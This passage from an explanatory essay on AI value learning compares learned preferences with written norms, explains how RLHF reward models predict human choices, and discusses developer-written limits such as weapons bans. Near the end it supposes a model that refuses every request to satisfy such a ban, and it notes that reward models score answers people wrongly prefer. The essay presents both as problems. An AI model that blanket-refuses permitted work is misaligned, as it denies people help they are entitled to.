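A defender of preferences can reply that the pupil also wants to pass the exam, so the tutor is serving a deeper preference. But some pupils don't care about the exam, and many people would still expect a tutor to teach them. A stronger reply is that people negotiating a standard need some way to judge it, and one obvious way is by how well it serves the preferences of everyone involved.

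*Resource-rational contractualism* suggests how the two readings might fit together. It proposes that human moral thinking approximates the agreements people would reach if they could bargain at length. Since they usually can't, they rely on rules and other shortcuts, which they can revise or override when a new case comes up. If this is right, a machine that learned only the rules would be reliable in familiar cases but wouldn't know when to set one aside. If it learned only preferences, it would have to work out a fair agreement from scratch every time, using preferences it had probably got partly wrong.

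Shared norms may also be easier to learn than individual preferences, because every courier in a town provides evidence about a rule they all follow, while evidence about one courier's feelings about mud comes only from that courier. But a norm that everyone follows may still be unjust, and negotiation helps only if the people the norm harms have a say.

### Limits that developers write down

Developers of large language models already combine learned rewards with limits. After fine-tuning a model on example answers, they commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices. A common formula gives the probability that someone prefers answer *a* to answer *b* as

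1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

where *r* is the learned reward. If *a* scores 2 more than *b*, the predicted probability of choosing *a* is 88 per cent. This is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator again, now choosing between two answers instead of four routes. The developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly. The method therefore has the same difficulty with human error as IRL, since an answer that people wrongly prefer gets a high score.

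OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that set out how the two companies want their models to behave. Both include limits that users can't remove, such as a ban on helping anyone make weapons capable of killing large numbers of people. The companies state these limits in writing rather than inferring them from anyone's conduct.

Behaviour would be a poor basis for a ban on biological weapons. Almost nobody makes them, but most people couldn't if they tried, and most have never wanted to. An observer with only a record of their behaviour couldn't tell whether they were also following a rule. The example of the courier and the lawn has the same problem, since a rule, a cart or a habit could each explain the same three hundred mornings. A written ban removes that ambiguity, although the model still has to learn how the words apply to requests the developers didn't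 foresee.

A model can comply with a ban on helping with weapons by refusing every request, just as a robot can keep off every lawn by staying at the depot. Developers therefore still need the learned reward, or something like it, to favor useful answers over refusals.
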